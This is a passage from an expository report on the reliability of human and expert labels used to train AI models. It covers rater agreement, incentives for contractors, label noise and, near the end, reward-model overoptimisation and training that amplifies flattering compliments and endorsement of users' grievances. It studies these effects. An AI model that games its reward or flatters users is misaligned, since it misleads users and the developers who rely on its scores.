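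The comparison does not hold at all when crowdworkers are usually wrong. A label that is right 30% of the time carries the same 0.12 bits as one that is right 70% of the time, but only someone who knows to reverse it can use that information. A reward model trained on such labels will learn the mistake, and adding more of them will reinforce it.

### Translators against the crowd

Only experiments can settle whether crowdworkers judging professional work make different mistakes or the same ones. Some of the best experiments are in translation, because researchers have paid people to rate translations for decades. An annual competition called WMT ranks translation programs partly on human ratings. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) took ten sets of translations for each of two language pairs from the 2020 competition, including some by human translators,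 and had new groups of raters judge them.

For Chinese to English, 70 crowdworkers scored the translations of 2,000 short segments on a scale from 0 to 6. Six professional translators used the same scale. Six other professionals marked up to five errors in each segment instead of scoring it. Each major error, such as a mistranslation, added five penalty points, most minor errors added one, and a segment too garbled to analyse received 25.

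Both groups of professionals ranked the two human translations first and second. The crowdworkers ranked them second and seventh, and barely distinguished between the ten translations, with average scores from 4.83 to 5.11. The competition's official results also came from crowdworkers, who rated only one of the human translations and placed it last of nine. Those raters had compared each translation with another English version rather than the Chinese original.

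The crowdworkers missed a substantial difference. The professionals who marked errors gave the best program 5.03 penalty points per segment and the better human translation 3.43, and major errors accounted for almost all of that gap. One group of professionals had used the same scale as the crowdworkers, so the scale can't explain the disagreement, although each segment got three professional ratings and only one from the crowd. Freitag and colleagues also found that some automatic metrics matched the professionals' judgments better than the crowdworkers did.

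Crowdworkers seem to err consistently towards leniency when they judge translations. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) describes an earlier project covering 11 languages, in which crowdworkers gave machine translations higher marks than professional translators did and corrected very little when asked to edit them. Bilingual crowdworkers also supplied the ratings behind a prominent 2018 claim that a program had matched human translators from Chinese to English. If most raters overlook the same errors, adding more raters only reinforces the mistaken judgment that the translation is good.

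On matters of style, a developer might reasonably favour ordinary readers' judgments over translators', because translators may hold a text to standards that readers don't share. That choice is harder to justify for major errors, because a translation that reverses the meaning of a contract serves its readers badly even if they don't notice.

Raters' credentials were not enough either. For English to German, the competition used researchers and translators instead of crowdworkers, but its official scores still placed one human translation last of ten. Both professional groups in the new study ranked the same translation third, behind the other two human translations. The competition collected fewer than one usable rating for every two segments, from about 100 people, so having too few ratings may partly explain the discrepancy.

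### What lay readers miss in a sympathetic reply

Chatbots' replies to people in distress are a harder case, since anybody can tell whether a reply feels kind. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) asked whether lay readers also notice what else a kind reply does. They had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist.

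They separated three things a reply can do: soothe, reframe the situation, or endorse the user's account of what happened and who is to blame. The friend and therapist versions both soothed more than the default, but the friend version endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist version did the opposite. Endorsing isn't always wrong, since some people really have been treated badly, but it can also harden a grievance that the user might have reconsidered.

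In a follow-up, 94 US adults recruited online rated 90 of the replies, with about three people rating each. Two raters with clinical training, recruited through a university counselling programme, independently coded 60 of them. In 30 instances, both clinical raters found a form of endorsement in a reply. The lay majority noticed 18 of these (60%), even though the questionnaire asked about the behaviour directly. They noticed soothing more often, at 86%.

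Their overall ratings were even less informative. They rated the default, friend and therapist replies 2.73, 2.87 and 2.78 for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, with no detectable difference between them. Preference labels from these people would have given a developer almost no signal against the friend replies' tendency to take the user's side.

Individual lay raters also agreed very little with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect reliability, a single rater scored 0.29 for soothing and 0.08 for endorsement. A standard formula says how much averaging helps. If one rater's reliability is r, the average of k raters has a reliability of:

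k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

To reach 0.8, a developer would need about ten lay raters per reply for soothing and 46 for endorsement. Even then, the ratings would dependably measure only what lay people notice in a reply, which may not be what a clinician would notice.

The two clinical raters were an imperfect standard because they sometimes disagreed with each other. They agreed least on endorsement, the behaviour that lay people found hardest to recognise. On a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, their agreement was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsement. With only 60 replies, the true figure for endorsement could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

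### How often ten physicians agree

If experts disagree, even a perfect model can't receive full reward from their labels. This limit is called the noise ceiling, and it rises as raters agree more. A German-language medical test gives a good estimate of it because ten physicians independently marked the same answers.

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, took questions from flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for their state examination. Five language models filled in the missing word or phrase on each card. Ten physicians then marked the answers to the same 200 questions as correct or incorrect, without discussing them, and abstained if a question was outside their expertise. They could see the flashcard's answer as they marked.

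Pairs of physicians gave the same verdict on an average of 84.1% of the answers. Several of the models were weak and most of their answers were wrong, so two people marking at random in the same proportions would have agreed nearly 60% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, was 0.612.

The raw figure can be turned into a noise ceiling. Suppose every answer really is correct or incorrect, and each physician gets it right with probability q, independently of the others. Two physicians agree when both are right or both are wrong:

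q² + (1 − q)² = 0.841, which gives q ≈ 0.91

A model that was always right would then match any one physician only 91% of the time, so a developer who tested it against a single physician's labels would record a 9% error rate even though the physician made all the errors. The same calculation for the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's raters gives a ceiling of about 84% on a perfect model's agreement with any one rater, generously assuming that each comparison had a right answer.

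A model can be accurate even when its agreement with human labels looks low, because the labels themselves contain errors. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, had several language models judge whether a summary was supported by its source article, a question on which human raters agreed 73% of the time. The models matched the human labels in 70% to 74% of cases. With 73% agreement, the raters themselves would be right about 84% of the time, and a model that matches their labels 74% of the time would be right about 85% of the time if its mistakes are unrelated to theirs.

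A physician can be expected to agree more often with a panel's majority than with one other physician. If the physicians' errors were independent, the majority of nine would almost always be right, and a tenth physician would match it about 91% of the time. The observed figure was 88.3%, which suggests that disagreements are not spread evenly and that some answers split the whole panel. For those answers, adding more physicians would measure the split more precisely but would not produce a clear verdict.

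There were few such cases. Philipp and colleagues assigned two physicians to each of the other 3,600 questions and added a third when the first two had not settled every answer. About 15% of the answers needed a third opinion, which resolved 92% of them. Only 2% of all the answers in the test had no majority.

These conditions were favourable because the answers were one line long and the solution was on the screen. Experts judging a ten-page memo have much more to disagree about. The physicians also agreed little on how hard each question was, with a chance-corrected score of only 0.21. A developer who asks experts to label tasks as easy, medium or hard, and pays or trains accordingly, should expect those labels to depend heavily on who supplied them.

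### Asking a narrower question

Some disagreement comes from the rating method rather than the experts. In translation, *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports pairwise agreement of 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English among professionals who marked individual errors. These figures are modest but well above those for other methods, including giving each translation an overall score.

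For *CQA-Eval* (2025), Bologna, Pan and colleagues hired six physicians to assess answers to 100 questions from real patients, each answered by a doctor, by GPT-4 and by a Llama model. Three physicians rated each answer on whether it was correct, whether it was relevant to the question, and whether it told the patient about risks. They rated some answers as a whole and others one sentence at a time.

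Rating answers sentence by sentence raised physicians' agreement on correctness from 0.74 to about 0.9, measured by a form of kappa, but cut their agreement on relevance from 0.71 to about 0.3. A physician can check a statement about a drug on its own, but needs the rest of the answer to judge whether it is relevant. Physicians agreed poorly on risks with either method, perhaps because they had to think of warnings the answer had left out.

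Rating whole answers also seems to have biased the physicians. When they judged each answer as a whole, they scored the doctors' answers 0.78 out of 1 for correctness and the two models' answers 0.92 and 0.93. When they judged sentence by sentence, the doctors' answers scored highest, at 0.99, against 0.98 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. The doctors' answers were the shortest, averaging 106 tokens against 124 and 170 for the models. Bologna and colleagues suspect that the physicians mistook length for accuracy, an error that medical training apparently gives limited protection against.

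The closer reading took nearly twice as long, at 460 seconds per answer compared with 239. Checking three randomly chosen sentences instead of six gave nearly the same ratings for about half the effort. That is reasonable for comparing two models over hundreds of answers, but it is a poor way to decide whether a particular answer is safe, because raters might not check the dangerous sentence.

### When disagreement is not a mistake

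The noise-ceiling calculation was based on the assumption that there is a right answer and that any rater who differs from it is wrong. That is true for a drug dose, but less clear for how many side effects to mention to an anxious patient. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, who may stand in for the developer, supply evidence, or decide on the public's behalf. How to treat disagreement depends on the role and, when raters supply evidence, that evidence may be about facts or about what a community thinks.

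| What the rater is asked about | Example | What a split vote means | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's preferences | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Someone has misread the developer's wishes | Take the majority, or let the developer overrule it |
| A fact | Is this medication dose correct? | Someone is wrong | Take the majority, preferably of people who know the field |
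| A community's standards | Is it offensive to repeat a word from a popular song? | The community is divided | Record the proportions |
| A decision for the public to make | Should the model take a stance on a political controversy? | People want different things | Use a procedure they would accept as fair |

Inter-rater agreement is a good sign in the first two rows but misleading in the others. If a company wants to know what the public finds offensive, it loses some of that information by dropping raters who disagree with the majority. Coyne also suggests that vague instructions may explain some of the low agreement in published work. InstructGPT's raters had to judge whether outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without being told whether to apply OpenAI's standards, their own or most people's.

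What a reward model should learn from a split among raters depends on whether they disagree about preferences or facts. Training on a seven-to-three split gives the preferred answer a modestly higher score, which is sensible when users would divide the same way. When seven pharmacists say a dose is safe and three say it is dangerous, the buyer should find out who is right before training on any of the labels.

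Professional work usually mixes these kinds of question in one document. A lawyer marking a contract clause may be checking whether it is enforceable, whether it suits the client's appetite for risk and whether it reads well. A single score for the clause doesn't show which of these caused a disagreement. Coyne recommends collecting a separate judgment on each quality that can be separated, with its own method for choosing raters and combining their answers. The physicians' results support this, since the physicians agreed well about correctness but poorly about warnings. Separate judgments could cost considerably more, and somebody would still have to decide how much each quality counts in the final reward.

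It can be hard to tell a mistake from a difference of professional opinion without knowing the experts' reasons. Phan (2026), in *The Judgment Paradox*, proposes storing every expert's verdict with a short justification and then having the experts review each other's reasons anonymously. Experts who agree would also give reasons, because two people who prefer an answer for unrelated reasons support it more strongly than two who both liked its polish. Nobody has tested the scheme, and it would multiply the time per label. It would take less time to ask for reasons only after two experts have disagreed, as they did on about 15% of the answers in the German test.

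### Giving better raters more weight

Where there is a right answer, a buyer can improve on the majority by working out who is reliable. The obvious way is to slip in questions with known answers, but that requires someone to know them. REALM, the method introduced earlier for learning each crowdworker's reliability during fine-tuning, avoids this. It gives rater i a skill βᵢ between 0 and 1, which sets the balance between the model's prediction and a random guess among K options:

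P(rater i gives label y) = βᵢ × P(model predicts y) + (1 − βᵢ) / K

For example, a rater might choose one of three possible labels to which the model gives only a 5% chance. If the rater's skill is 0.9, the formula gives 0.045 for a considered judgment and 0.033 for a lucky guess, so the probability that the label is a considered judgment is 57%. If the rater's skill is 0.1, the two figures are 0.005 and 0.3, and the probability is under 2%. The label's influence on the model depends on this probability, so the skilled rater's label has about 35 times as much influence. Training adjusts the raters' skill values at the same time as the model.

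Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had labelled as personal attacks or not. They used labels from the 150 workers who agreed most with the official answers and the 150 who agreed least. A mid-sized model trained on majority votes was right 84.9% of the time. Accuracy rose to 91.6% with an older method that estimates each worker's error rates before training, and to 93.5% with REALM, close to the 96.3% from training on the official answers. On a second set of comments, majority voting did worse than training on every label, because careless workers often outvoted careful ones.

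Choosing the best and worst workers made the gains from weighting raters look larger than they would be in an ordinary pool. Weighting made no difference when raters were about equally good, as in a set of Reddit comments labelled by trained staff. A data company that has already screened its experts well may therefore gain little from weighting them.

REALM has a more serious problem with preference labels, which offer only two choices. A guess between two options is right half the time, so it is hard to distinguish from a real judgment. In simulations with four or five options, REALM estimated the skill of a rater who was right 90% of the time fairly accurately, at between 0.81 and 0.96. With two options, it put an equally good rater at 0.28 to 0.44, though it still ranked the raters in the right order.

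Judging raters against a model that learned from those same raters is also somewhat circular. If most of them share a misconception, a rater who knows better could look careless. In a simulation of a mild version of this problem, REALM still identified the reliable rater when two unreliable ones leaned towards the same wrong options. The models' existing knowledge may have helped, since the questions were mostly common sense and school science. On a point of tax law that the model doesn't know either, it would have less information for identifying the reliable rater.

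A single skill score per person is crude as well, since a cardiologist may be excellent on heart failure and no better than a medical student on skin rashes. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, let reliability depend on both the rater and the question. They multiplied the difference in rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula by a factor β, which is high when the question falls within the rater's field:

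P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

If answer A's reward is 1 higher than answer B's, a rater with β = 3 prefers A 95% of the time, while a rater with β = 0.2 prefers it only 55% of the time. In practice, it therefore matters which raters are asked about which questions.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested this on two simple simulated control tasks, with four simulated raters who each had a different specialty. When a figure had to learn to walk, sending each comparison to a randomly chosen rater produced an average score of 259, and sending it to the best-qualified rater produced 890. When the task was balancing a pole on a cart, the scores were 396 and 756, with considerable variation between runs. The sizes of these gains are weak evidence about language models, and the program was given each simulated rater's exact skill on every question. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge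 that this information isn't available for real people.

They also point out that some comparisons fall outside everyone's specialty. If one answer is strong on the heart and weak on the kidneys, and the other is the reverse, neither a heart specialist nor a kidney specialist can say which is better overall. Choosing pairs that differ within a single field avoids the problem, but using this method alone lowered the score in the pole-balancing task, possibly because very similar pairs taught the program little. The method worked better when combined with a preference for pairs on which the reward model's predictions were uncertain.

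Experts can supply some of the missing information by saying when a question is beyond them. The German physicians abstained more often as the questions got harder, with the typical rate rising from 2.7% on the easiest to 13.7% on the hardest. But they varied widely in how readily they abstained. On the hardest questions, a quarter of them did so less than 8% of the time and another quarter more than 41%. These physicians were also co-authors of the study and had no reason to hide what they didn't know, whereas a contractor paid by the task could lose money with every abstention.

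## Do hired experts deliver their expertise under contract conditions?

A physician who rates answers for a data company often doesn't know who will use the ratings, may have a target time for each one, and can lose the job without warning. Under these conditions, a physician who knows the right rating can still submit a careless one or one generated by a chatbot.

Most of what outsiders know about these conditions comes from interviews, such as those in Dzieza's investigation, which The Verge and New York magazine published in March 2026. The interviews show how bad data can arise, but not how often it does, because they cover only a few dozen workers and people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter.

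### Hiring by automated interview

In 2023 Mercor's founders could no longer vet applicants by hand, so they built an AI interviewer that conducts a 20-minute video assessment, according to Contrary Research. A marketing writer whom Dzieza calls Katya found its questions surprisingly specific to her résumé. Such an interview may expose an invented career, but it is a weaker test of whether a lawyer can find the mistake in a ten-page memo. OpenAI's 2022 screening had candidates do the work they were applying for, ranking outputs and writing answers. Some Mercor projects also add their own assessments.

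Scale AI's "Bulba Experts" programme, which was supposed to supply Google with work by authorities in their fields, is the clearest example of what can go wrong. Internal documents obtained by Inc. magazine describe contributors flooding it with spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, false information and GPT-written text, as Futurism reported. Scale called the story inaccurate and said it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before delivery, in a statement quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025). Both accounts could be largely true. The documents are evidence that contributors submitted spam and that somebody at Scale noticed, but they don't show how much of it reached Google.

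Even well-vetted experts may get work that uses little of their expertise. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes a journalist at Meta who checks AI-generated videos for visual flaws and says he isn't using his journalism skills at all. Another, in India, anonymised images and identified languages for the data company Invisible Technologies. By contrast, a third journalist, at xAI, traced how the chatbot Grok had arrived at its answers about politics and crime and corrected the facts it had made up.

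### Less time for harder tasks

The journalist in India earned more for completing more tasks, which rewards speed whether or not the work is right. Companies often combine hourly pay with target times, which can also reward speed. On Mercor, a program called Insightful records what contractors do on their computers and prompts them to confirm they are working if they stop typing for a few minutes. Mercor can deduct time that the program classes as unproductive. Typing is a poor measure of expert judgment, since a radiologist types nothing while studying a scan. Data companies say they need the software to count hours accurately and to catch people using AI.

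Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed said that demands grew while the time allowed and the pay shrank. One, a television producer, switched Insightful off while he read instructions and worked unpaid when he ran over the target. His data may well have been fine. The target for a retail expert hired to write stumpers fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She asked Copilot and ChatGPT to make her requests harder, then had another chatbot make the result sound more human.

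Time limits probably also affect people who never cheat. When Bologna and colleagues had physicians check answers sentence by sentence, the physicians agreed much more about correctness but took nearly twice as long. A company that halves the time allowed is likely to get quick overall impressions instead. Workers were already complaining about time pressure in 2023. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* cites a Bloomberg report from that year in which people reviewing answers from Google's chatbot Bard described working at "breakneck speeds" for as little as $14 an hour.

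Dzieza traces much of this pressure to how developers buy data. For example, a developer finds that its model is weak in chemistry, orders a batch of chemistry tasks, and pauses the project to see whether they help. It then orders something slightly different. The new instructions make each task slower, so the data company's quote is now too low, and the company cuts pay or shortens the target time per task. When tasks arrive, contractors race to claim them before they run out.

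Projects also end without warning. Ruth Fowler, a screenwriter whose account Longreads excerpted, joined and lost seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026, each time without an explanation. Mercor has responded to such complaints by saying that project work can pause or end at any time and that it tries to give as much notice as possible. Sudden endings waste what raters have learned about a task and deprive them of feedback. A man who was teaching voice models to respond with the right degree of feeling found his dashboard on Surge AI's platform empty one morning and never learned whether his work had been bad.

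Contractors usually know the developer only as "the client", and confidentiality agreements forbid them to describe their work in detail. This secrecy protects developers, whose orders would show competitors where their models are weak. But an expert often needs to know what an answer is for. A lawyer can't say whether a summary of a lease is good without knowing whether it is meant for a judge or a tenant. When contractors asked for guidance, the television producer said, a manager might send back a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes with the words "Use your judgment". Secrecy also prevents experts from building a reputation, and a reputation is part of what keeps a consultant careful.

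Raters who see a problem may hesitate to report it. According to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, a team of "super raters" at GlobalLogic, a Google subcontractor, checked and rewrote answers from Gemini and Google's AI search summaries. The team included writers and teachers. GlobalLogic workers published a letter in April 2025 calling for fairer pay and job security, and the company declined to comment to The Nation (2025). In September almost 250 people lost their jobs there after several had complained about pay, AFP reported. The timing doesn't prove that the complaints led to the dismissals, but it would make a cautious rater think twice before telling a manager that the instructions make no sense. Many could not afford to lose the job. Futurism cites a study in which about 86% of data workers had struggled to pay their bills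 in the previous year.

### Why the employer can't simply check

Data companies rate their contractors. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that spreadsheets Scale AI left open to the public marked contractors as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating". Such labels are hard to assign correctly when no answer key exists.

Economists call this a principal-agent problem, because one party pays for effort that only the other can observe. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to preference labels. It considers a rater who judges a share η of the comparisons carefully and chooses at random for the rest. The company wants η close to 1 but can't work it out from the finished model, because training mixes one person's labels with those of many others and often with AI feedback.

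The obvious check is to have a trusted expert judge some of the same comparisons. Suppose a share p of competent people would prefer answer A, and that the auditor is one of them, chosen at random. The rater and the auditor then agree with probability:

P(agree) = 1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)²

If competent people split 70 to 30 on each comparison, a rater who is always careful agrees with the auditor only 58% of the time. A rater who guesses at random on a fifth of the comparisons agrees 56.4% of the time. The table shows how many items it takes to tell them apart with a 5% risk of accusing the careful rater and a 5% risk of passing the other.

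| Check | Always careful | Careful four times in five | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor, where people split 70 to 30 | 58.0% | 56.4% | about 10,000 |
| Auditor, where people split 95 to 5 | 90.5% | 82.4% | about 190 |
| Same rater judges the item twice | 95% | 86% | about 110 |

The last row assumes that a careful rater contradicts their own earlier verdict 5% of the time.

Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated a best case for real data, in which the auditor knows exactly how people would split on every item. Even then, three of four public datasets required between 100 and 500 audited labels per rater. For a rater who labels 1,000 comparisons a week, that could mean auditing a few hundred every week, and someone would also have to check the auditors' work.

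### Repeats, hidden tests and bonuses

As a remedy, Liu, Wang and colleagues propose showing raters some items twice. This needs no auditor, and it works even where tastes differ, because it compares each rater only with themselves. Its weakness is that it assumes careless raters answer at random. It would miss a rater who always picks the longer answer or a doctor with a firm misconception, because both would answer consistently.

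Hidden test items, called golden questions, can catch the first of these. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend test items that have a clear answer and look like ordinary work. They used a reward model to select the comparisons it was most certain about. On most of the six datasets, the model matched the human labels more than 90% of the time in the tenth of comparisons where it was most certain. They then tried the items on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a marketplace for research participants. People who got every hidden item right were more accurate on the remaining work than people who missed one. The gap was wider than with the usual attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option.

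Test comparisons that a reward model already judges with confidence are good at catching inattentive raters. But they can't show whether a cardiologist knows more than the model, and the developer is paying for that extra knowledge. Harder items need an answer key from other experts. Test items also become less effective over time because contractors can warn one another about them. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using a few tens to a hundred, since a small set is easier to game.

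Suppose the company now pays a bonus to everyone who passes. Raters who know roughly where the pass mark is can ease off until they are just above it. Adding test items reduces the role of luck, which makes it safer for a rater to aim low. In the mathematical model, this considerably slows the gains from testing. The company's shortfall, compared with observing effort directly, shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of test items. Going from 50 items to 200 would cut it by a factor of about 2.3.

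Liu, Wang and colleagues show that a bonus that rises steadily with the score works better than one tied to a single pass mark. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so quadrupling the amount of testing cuts it to a quarter, and no other payment scheme improves faster. These results assume that raters weigh any extra effort against the expected pay. Even if real people are less calculating, a single pass mark gives them no financial reason to do better than pass.

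### When agreement pays

A company without an answer key can give the same item to two people and reward them for agreeing. This encourages care when most experts would reach the right answer, but it penalizes those who notice what their colleagues miss. Suppose three in ten pharmacists would notice a dangerous drug interaction in a model's answer. If the bonus for matching a randomly chosen colleague is $2, a pharmacist who notices the interaction can expect $0.60 for reporting it and $1.40 for keeping quiet, so the bonus pays more for withholding the knowledge the company hired them for.

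Economists and computer scientists have designed schemes, known as peer prediction, to reward honest answers without an answer key. In some versions, raters earn credit only if they agree with each other more often on the same item than on unrelated items. A rater who labels every answer safe therefore earns nothing. But a pharmacist who rates correctly may still do badly if most other raters make the same mistake on the same items.

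Agreement between contractors can also be misleading, because those who consult the same chatbot will tend to give the same labels. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) adapts peer prediction to detect such labels from the information they carry, since a one-word label has no writing style to examine. If two people agree with each other on an item and the chatbot disagrees with both, they probably looked at the item themselves.

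Raters can also be checked without using test items or comparing them with colleagues. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, show people answers from a stronger and a weaker model without saying which is which. If attentive people prefer the stronger model 70% of the time, someone who picks it only half the time is probably guessing. However, the company has to know how often attentive people prefer the stronger model. A person who picks it 60% of the time could be fully attentive if the models are close, or attentive to only a fifth of the items if the stronger one always wins. Cai and Li suggest estimating this rate by having engineers or language experts label a few dozen comparisons. The method is meant for ordinary chatbot users and could give wrong results for specialists, since a tax lawyer who keeps spotting subtle errors in the stronger model's answers would look careless.

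### Chatbots and sabotage

Data companies also have contractors review one another's work, partly to catch people using AI. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal instructions for reviewers. Under these instructions, reviewers may not use detection software, because it is unreliable, or explain their suspicions, because that would help cheats hide. They look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Reviewers could therefore suspect a fluent writer who knows the subject well, especially as target times push everyone to work fast, and they might pass the retail expert who had a chatbot disguise her requests.

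One contractor told Cox that in a group of thousands "there are tons that have been caught" using AI. Another admitted using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had employed two of Cox's sources, said its contracts prohibit using language models for projects and it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. Dismissals are a poor measure of how common the practice is, since they also depend on how closely a company checks.

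The best-known estimate of chatbot use among crowdworkers comes from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West's *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They had Mechanical Turk workers summarise research abstracts, then used keystroke data and a program trained to recognise machine-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% had used a language model. Summarising is unusually easy to hand to a chatbot, so the figure can't be applied to lawyers writing rubrics. Chatbots have also become much better at legal work since then, which makes them more tempting for lawyers to use.

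Deliberate sabotage is harder to detect than laziness. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose between outputs at random or purposely chose the worst one, but doubted that it mattered with hundreds of other people rating. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, one saboteur among many raters does have little effect. If 80% of honest raters prefer answer A to answer B, the reward model learns to score A higher than B by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If one rater in 100 always picks the answer they think is worse, A's share of the votes falls to 79.4% and the score gap to 1.35. But in a narrow specialty, three people might supply all the labels, and one such saboteur would cut A's share to 60% and the gap to 0.41.

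### How much do bad labels harm a model?

Reward models can tolerate a lot of random labelling error. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) describes an experiment that swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of comparisons. The reward models' accuracy held up at first, while their confidence fell. This is expected, because if a fifth of the labels are reversed, an 80% preference looks like a 68% one, which still puts the better answer ahead. Such errors may do more harm to the language model trained on these labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Gao and colleagues in which noisier preference labels led to worse results in summarising and dialogue.

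Real preference data can be very noisy. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), an automatic method flagged 39% of the labels in Anthropic's public preference data. Bai and colleagues disagreed with their crowdworkers at a similar rate, in 37% of cases. Neither figure separates tired or careless raters from people who liked a different answer.

More recent experiments corrupt the answer keys in training with verifiable rewards, and their results conflict. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that making 20% to 30% of the answers wrong lowered mathematics scores and that no level of noise was safe. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports results close to those of clean training with up to 30% noise in most settings. The effect depended heavily on the model, with Qwen tolerating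 as much as 70% noise on mathematics and science problems and Llama getting worse at 50%.

If an expert gets the answer key from a chatbot, some of the errors in it will tend to be ones the model in training also makes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) summarises the closest experiment, in which the wrong answers came from the model's own errors. Scores on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points on average when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was. If only a few contractors cheat, the damage to the model may therefore be modest, and the developer mainly loses the expert knowledge it paid for.

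The accuracy of whoever judges the answers may matter more. *Checking the Checkers* covers another experiment, in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left a model worse than before training, while judges at 92% or more improved it. Those figures come from training with automatic scoring, so they are only suggestive for human judges. An expert who is right 95% of the time when careful, but guesses randomly between two answers on 30% of items, is right about 81.5% of the time overall.

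None of these experiments varied people's working conditions. A data company could do so by randomly giving its experts either eight hours or three and a half for a task, training one copy of a small model on each group's work, and having other experts grade the models' outputs blind.

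## How does rating whole answers shape a model's behaviour?

A reward model can average out many careless errors, but not the habits that most raters share. A rater who has a few minutes and no way to check an answer has to judge it by visible features such as its length and how confident it sounds. The reward model learns to favour these features, and training then amplifies them in the model's answers.

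In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how much different faults affect raters' scores. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of 900 texts from 1 to 5, and another group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Refusals are also far easier to spot, and crowdworkers agreed about them at 0.94, compared with 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement.

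The researchers also included answers written for a different request. Crowdworkers rightly rated these as irrelevant, but they also rated them as less accurate, even though the answers were no less true. A bad first impression apparently affected every other judgment. Asking raters about each quality separately, as Coyne recommends, may therefore produce ratings that are less independent than they seem.

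### How a slight preference becomes a habit

A preference that is barely noticeable in the labels can change a model a great deal. If training runs until it can no longer improve the objective described earlier (reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model), the odds of the model giving answer A instead of answer B change like this:

new odds = old odds × exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β )

Here r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose 10% of the starting model's answers open by complimenting the user's question, and raters prefer the version with the compliment 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this preference corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a compliment by about 7.4, so 45% of answers contain one. With β = 0.05, the share rises to 86%.

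Developers usually stop training earlier than this, but raters with a mild preference for compliments could still produce a model that gives them most of the time. No rater, whether a cardiologist or a crowdworker, would notice, because each one judges a single pair of answers and can't tell that the model opened its last fifty replies in the same way.

### When higher scores mean worse answers

The earlier calculation about picking the best of 16 X-ray reports assumed that a judge's errors are random. If they are, choosing from more reports always helps, though each additional report helps less. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that this pattern does not hold for real reward models.

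"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human raters, because having people check thousands of answers would have cost too much. The researchers treated the large model's scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers for a small reward model's score and scored the same answers with the large one. The large model's score rose at first, levelled off and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

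Two formulas fitted the true score closely. Both use a distance d, which measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write:

- picking the best of n answers: true score = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: true score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The numbers α and β depend on the reward model (this β is unrelated to the penalty above). For the best of n answers, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The table shows the shape of the curve for made-up values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, with a learned score equal to d.

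| Answers to choose from | Learned score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The true score peaks at about 150 answers in this example. A developer who watched only the learned score would see steady progress throughout. Gao and colleagues worked out the first formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

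More labels and larger reward models gave better results and a smaller fall in the true score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models were hardly better than guessing. Penalizing the model for drifting from its starting point worked much like stopping training early and brought no better answers at a given distance from that point, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. Methods that drop the separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the true score.

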